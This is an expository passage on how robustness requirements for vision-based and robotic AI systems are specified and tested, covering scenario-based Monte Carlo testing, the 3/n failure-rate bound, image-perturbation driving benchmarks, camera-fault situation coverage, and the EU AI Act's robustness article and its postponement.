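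A list of operating conditions has a meaningful scale because a buyer can measure lux or millimetres of rain per hour. It can also rule out a screen in front of the lens without mentioning pixels. But the listed conditions don't determine the images. A window and a ceiling lamp can both provide 500 lux and cast quite different shadows, and a list that specifies only brightness doesn't distinguish them.

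The conditions also affect how well the system has to see. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge stop-sign detectors by whether a car can still stop in time. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 26 m on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). If the operating conditions include wet roads, the car must therefore recognise the sign from about twice as far away. In the study's tests, which were mostly in simulation, fog and a low sun impaired the detectors most, and detection was worse at longer distances.

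### Scenario files instead of uncertainty sets

Tedrake, in *Deployable Robotics (Part II)*, compares how control theorists and robot companies describe what a machine must withstand. Robust control describes possible disturbances with simple sets, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and has strong results for them. Companies write requirements as objectives and constraints on a list of scenarios. A scenario file gives each parameter, starting position and source of noise as an exact value or a distribution, and the success criteria are constraints on the outcome. For the arm, one constraint might be that the mug ends upright in the rack.

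In Monte Carlo testing, a program draws random values, runs the simulation and checks the constraints many times. According to Tedrake, the first bugs it finds are in the simulator, and later ones are in the robot. In one test, a dish-loading robot determined that it could place a mug, began to load it, and then stopped because the rack appeared to be closed. After another failure, the engineers switched to a motion planning method that depended less on the rack's starting position.

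He reports in his slides that "naive Monte Carlo has been sufficient (so far)", where "naive" means random draws with no search for difficult cases. This is evidence from one development project. Random sampling finds common faults quickly, but a fault that occurs once in a million runs takes about a million runs to find.

Researchers also use random scenarios for training, a method called domain randomization. A controller learns by trial and error in simulations with varying parameters, and researchers hope the real world will be like one more variation. For the four-legged robot ANYmal, researchers varied the masses of the parts by up to 15% and the centres of mass by up to 2 cm. These are still simple ranges, like those in robust control. A kitchen has far more to vary, and Tedrake asks whether his team would have to simulate napkins, ketchup and soba noodles. The computation can also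 be enormous. In a 2019 talk, Tedrake quotes OpenAI's figure of roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube.

### What 10,000 successes prove

The 3/N bound on a classifier's error rate also works for trials of a whole machine. If the arm places mugs in n independent trials and its true failure rate is p, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

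(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the engineer can claim a failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.047%.

The calculation is attractive because it needs no model of the camera, the network or the kitchen. However, showing a failure rate of one in a million requires 3 million trials without a failure. At 30 seconds per trial, one arm would have to work continuously for almost three years. A hundred simulations running in parallel could finish in about ten days, but the rate would then apply only to simulated kitchens.

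Two common shortcuts invalidate the calculation. The first is counting thousands of images from ten drives as thousands of independent trials, even though neighbouring images show nearly the same scene. The second is repairing a fault and rerunning the same 10,000 trials. A clean result then doesn't justify the 0.03% figure, because the engineers adjusted the arm to pass those trials, so they need to draw new ones.

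The bound also holds only for the distribution the trials came from. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in the trials, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the trials. Suppose cooking by one dim lamp made up 1% of the trials but makes up half of the arm's work in one household. Then k is 50, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. The bound does not cover situations that never occurred in the trials, because no value of k is large enough for them, and it does not cover deliberate attacks.

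An average failure rate can also hide how failures are distributed. A rate of 0.03% could mean that every arm fails three times in 10,000, or that the arm always fails in about one kitchen in 3,300. The 4 N margin from the first section has no such exceptions, as long as the arm matches its equation.

Aviation has used statistical claims of this kind. Tedrake's example is the safety study for ACAS II, a system that reduces the risk of mid-air collisions and is mandatory on most aircraft in Europe. The study took its distribution of encounters from European radar data collected in 1998 and 2000. Its main risk figures assume perfect surveillance and ideal pilot responses. The analysts combined figures for various responses with estimated probabilities of other events to get the risk for the whole system. Anyone who doubts the result can therefore question a particular assumption, such as whether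 traffic in 2000 resembles traffic today. The maker of a kitchen robot would need comparable data on kitchens to make a similar claim.

### Test suites of altered images

Many researchers apply a fixed set of changes to existing images instead of using scenarios. *PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 60 models that locate the joints of people and animals, using ten kinds of image damage at five strengths. One network, HRNet-W48, scored 75.6 out of 100 on clean photographs of people, 57.5 on average over the damaged ones, and 50.3 under blur and noise. These averages depend on the strengths the researchers chose, so the same network would have scored higher with milder blur.

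In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and kept 32. They dropped rotations, reflections and others that could leave even a person unable to tell how to steer, as well as a blur that was too slow to compute during a drive. For each of the 32, they increased the strength until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five levels.

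The tests used one network that labels every pixel of a street scene and another, DAVE-2, that steers a car and controls its speed. DAVE-2 was trained separately for two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The labelling score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. Each driving figure is the share of 50 runs (ten roads at five strengths) in which the car reached the end of the road.

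| Perturbation | Labelling score | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Black zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

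Snow barely affected the labelling but stopped the car in 70% of the Udacity runs, while scattered pixels harmed the labelling but had little effect on the driving. The labelling and driving networks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the closed loop, but it does show that a good labelling score can't replace a driving test. The dangerous changes also differ between the two simulators, probably because the simulated cars move differently, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. This makes it hard to say which figures would apply to a real car.

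The 50 runs with zigzag lines produced no failures. If the runs had been random draws, this would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. But they used ten chosen roads at five chosen strengths, so the figures are not estimates of how often a car would fail in ordinary fog or snow.

In *PerturbationDrive*, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) describe a newer version of the testing software. They inspected its 38 static perturbations (those applied to single frames) by hand and chose a standard set that preserves the meaning of the scene. Three assessors independently judged the level at which a person could no longer confidently tell how to drive, and the strongest perturbation level is just below the one they agreed on. The software also adds moving effects, such as drops that collect on the lens and slide down it.

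This procedure addresses the need to know the right answer, and it takes a reasonable amount of work because people judge kinds of change instead of every image. Their judgment may still be wrong for some images, since fog that leaves a straight road readable could hide a bend. The shifted image in the 2025 benchmark is also hard to judge because it resembles the view from a different position in the lane. The network may be steering correctly for the position shown in the image, even though that steering is wrong for the car's actual position.

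Dropping rotations has the opposite drawback, because it excludes realistic small tilts along with pointless tests such as an upside-down road. A camera bracket can easily slip by two degrees. The levels also have no physical unit, so a driver can't tell from "fog level 3" how many metres of visibility the car needs.

### Requirements from the causes of bad images

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, begin with what can go wrong with a car's camera. They sort the causes into five groups and give each cause a few possible states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, low (tolerable for the network) or high (bad enough to impair detection). Combining the states within a group, and removing combinations that can't occur, produces a grid of situations:

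| Group | Example of a cause | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in manufacture | misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | scratches, dirt | 108 |
| Environment | low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each situation then becomes part of a requirement. In the paper's example, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. This applies under the conditions in the first row of the grid, where the camera has no fault. Engineers can see which situations still have no test, which a list of altered images doesn't show.

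The paper is a proposal without experiments. The number of situations could also become unmanageable. The five grids contain 252 situations, and a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate takes 3,000 failure-free trials in each, or 756,000 trials in total. But the grids combine causes only within a group, so none includes a scratched lens in low light. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million situations, which would need some 240 billion trials. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical situations to future work.

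The worst rows also need a different requirement. If a "high" scratch is by definition one that impairs detection, it makes little sense to require normal detection through it. It would be better to require the car to notice the scratch and slow down or stop.

### What standards and the EU AI Act ask for

Some official definitions of robustness are still far broader than any test could support. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, describes robustness as keeping the same level of performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, this includes circumstances such as a covered camera lens. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is more precise. It sets out how to prove properties of a network with formal methods, such as those used in verifiers. One of these properties, stability, is a robustness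 specification for which the user still has to choose the admissible set.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues object that the article provides no metrics or thresholds. They say a usable requirement must state both what should remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the article.

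The vagueness is partly deliberate. The same article applies to software that grades exams and software that reads medical scans, and no single list of perturbations would suit both, so the Act leaves the detail to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues accept this arrangement but doubt that general standards will be specific enough. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that companies can extend.

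The duty doesn't apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the later date applies to products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, including medical devices.

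The robots and vehicles discussed so far mostly fall outside Section A. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too, which would include an industrial version of the arm. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Union explains that Section B systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the AI Act. Each sector's laws will instead include corresponding requirements in due course. The European Commission must write the requirements for machinery so that they apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the machinery regulation are not yet available.

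### Failures between the tests and outside the list

Fixed test levels can miss a failure that lies between them. The steering networks, for example, made their worst errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. Random sampling partly solves this problem. If a network fails over 2% of the range of fog densities, five fixed levels may all miss the failure, but 150 densities drawn uniformly at random have a 95% chance of finding it.

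Testers can also search for failures. Leonhard and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the most revealing tests and varies them to create new ones. Each test has four parameters: the number of turns, the road curvature, and the kind and strength of the perturbation. The algorithm works better if the kinds of perturbation are ordered, so the researchers first ranked them by how much they disrupted driving in 2,450 tests. By default, the search runs up to 7,500 simulations of 30 seconds each.

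A search is better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. It favours difficult tests, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to its results. A search that finds no faults may also have missed the conditions that cause them. Tedrake says that search methods work at scale and find rare events, but that the performance bounds they give are only empirical and often weak.

Random draws and searches can vary only what someone has put in the scenario file. In the simulations for the dish-loading robot, the racks that the robot wasn't handling always started at position zero until the engineers made those positions random. Similarly, the list of camera faults that Shahbeigi and colleagues use leaves out reflections that make objects appear twice.

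Testers can reply that a machine with varied enough training doesn't need to have met every condition, and the 2025 benchmark offers some support for this. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 on altered images, many of them unrealistic, and then tested it in weather that the simulator rendered differently. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain, and from 64% to 78% in clear conditions. The test used only about 15 roads, so each road accounts for roughly seven percentage points. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, probably contains a misprint, because the paper lists only seven failures there before retraining. The researchers caution that gains in simulation may not carry over to real roads.

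Tedrake hypothesizes that a robot needs only a "sufficiently rich sandbox" before it is deployed, followed by continual improvement as the whole fleet learns. A failure in one customer's kitchen would become a new test scenario, and every robot would receive the correction. This approach is easier to accept for a kitchen robot that may break mugs than for a car, because a car maker may discover missing scenarios through crashes.
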